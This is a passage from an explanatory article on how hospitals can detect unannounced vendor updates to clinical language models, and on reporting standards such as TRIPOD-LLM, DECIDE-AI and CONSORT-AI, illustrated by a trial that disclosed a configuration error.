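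All of this requires the hospital to know when the model has changed. Yost and colleagues note that vendors update models without notice, and cite a study in which a commercial model's accuracy on a simple task fell from 84% to 51% in four months. Checking a random sample of outputs would catch such changes slowly. To detect a doubling of serious errors from 2% to 4%, a hospital would have to review about 1,100 outputs from before the change and 1,100 from after it. At 100 a month, reviewing the second set would take nearly a year. Rerunning a fixed set of cases every week is much faster, though it won't reveal new kinds of patients or changes in how staff use the tool. A contract that fixes the model's version and requires notice of updates would help with both kinds of check.

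Published studies often omit details that a hospital would need for these comparisons. Yost and colleagues cite a review of radiology studies in which 21.5% gave the language model's version and the date of use, and 43.0% gave the full prompts. Several reporting standards address this. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or test language models, and covers how researchers prompted the model and which version they used. DECIDE-AI is for early use with patients, and covers how people worked with the tool and what went wrong. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials, and requires researchers to describe the AI system, the information it needs, how it fits into clinical work and how they handled its errors.

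Agweyu and colleagues followed the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines. They reported the model's release and settings, and disclosed a configuration error that briefly gave some control-group clinicians access to the tool, affecting 45 visits. Readers can judge from this disclosure that the error was too small to explain the result.

Following a standard makes a study easier to judge, but does not make its methods sound or its tool safe. The standards work only if researchers use them, and Yost and colleagues say that reporting has not improved since TRIPOD-LLM came out. They want journals and regulators to require such checks.
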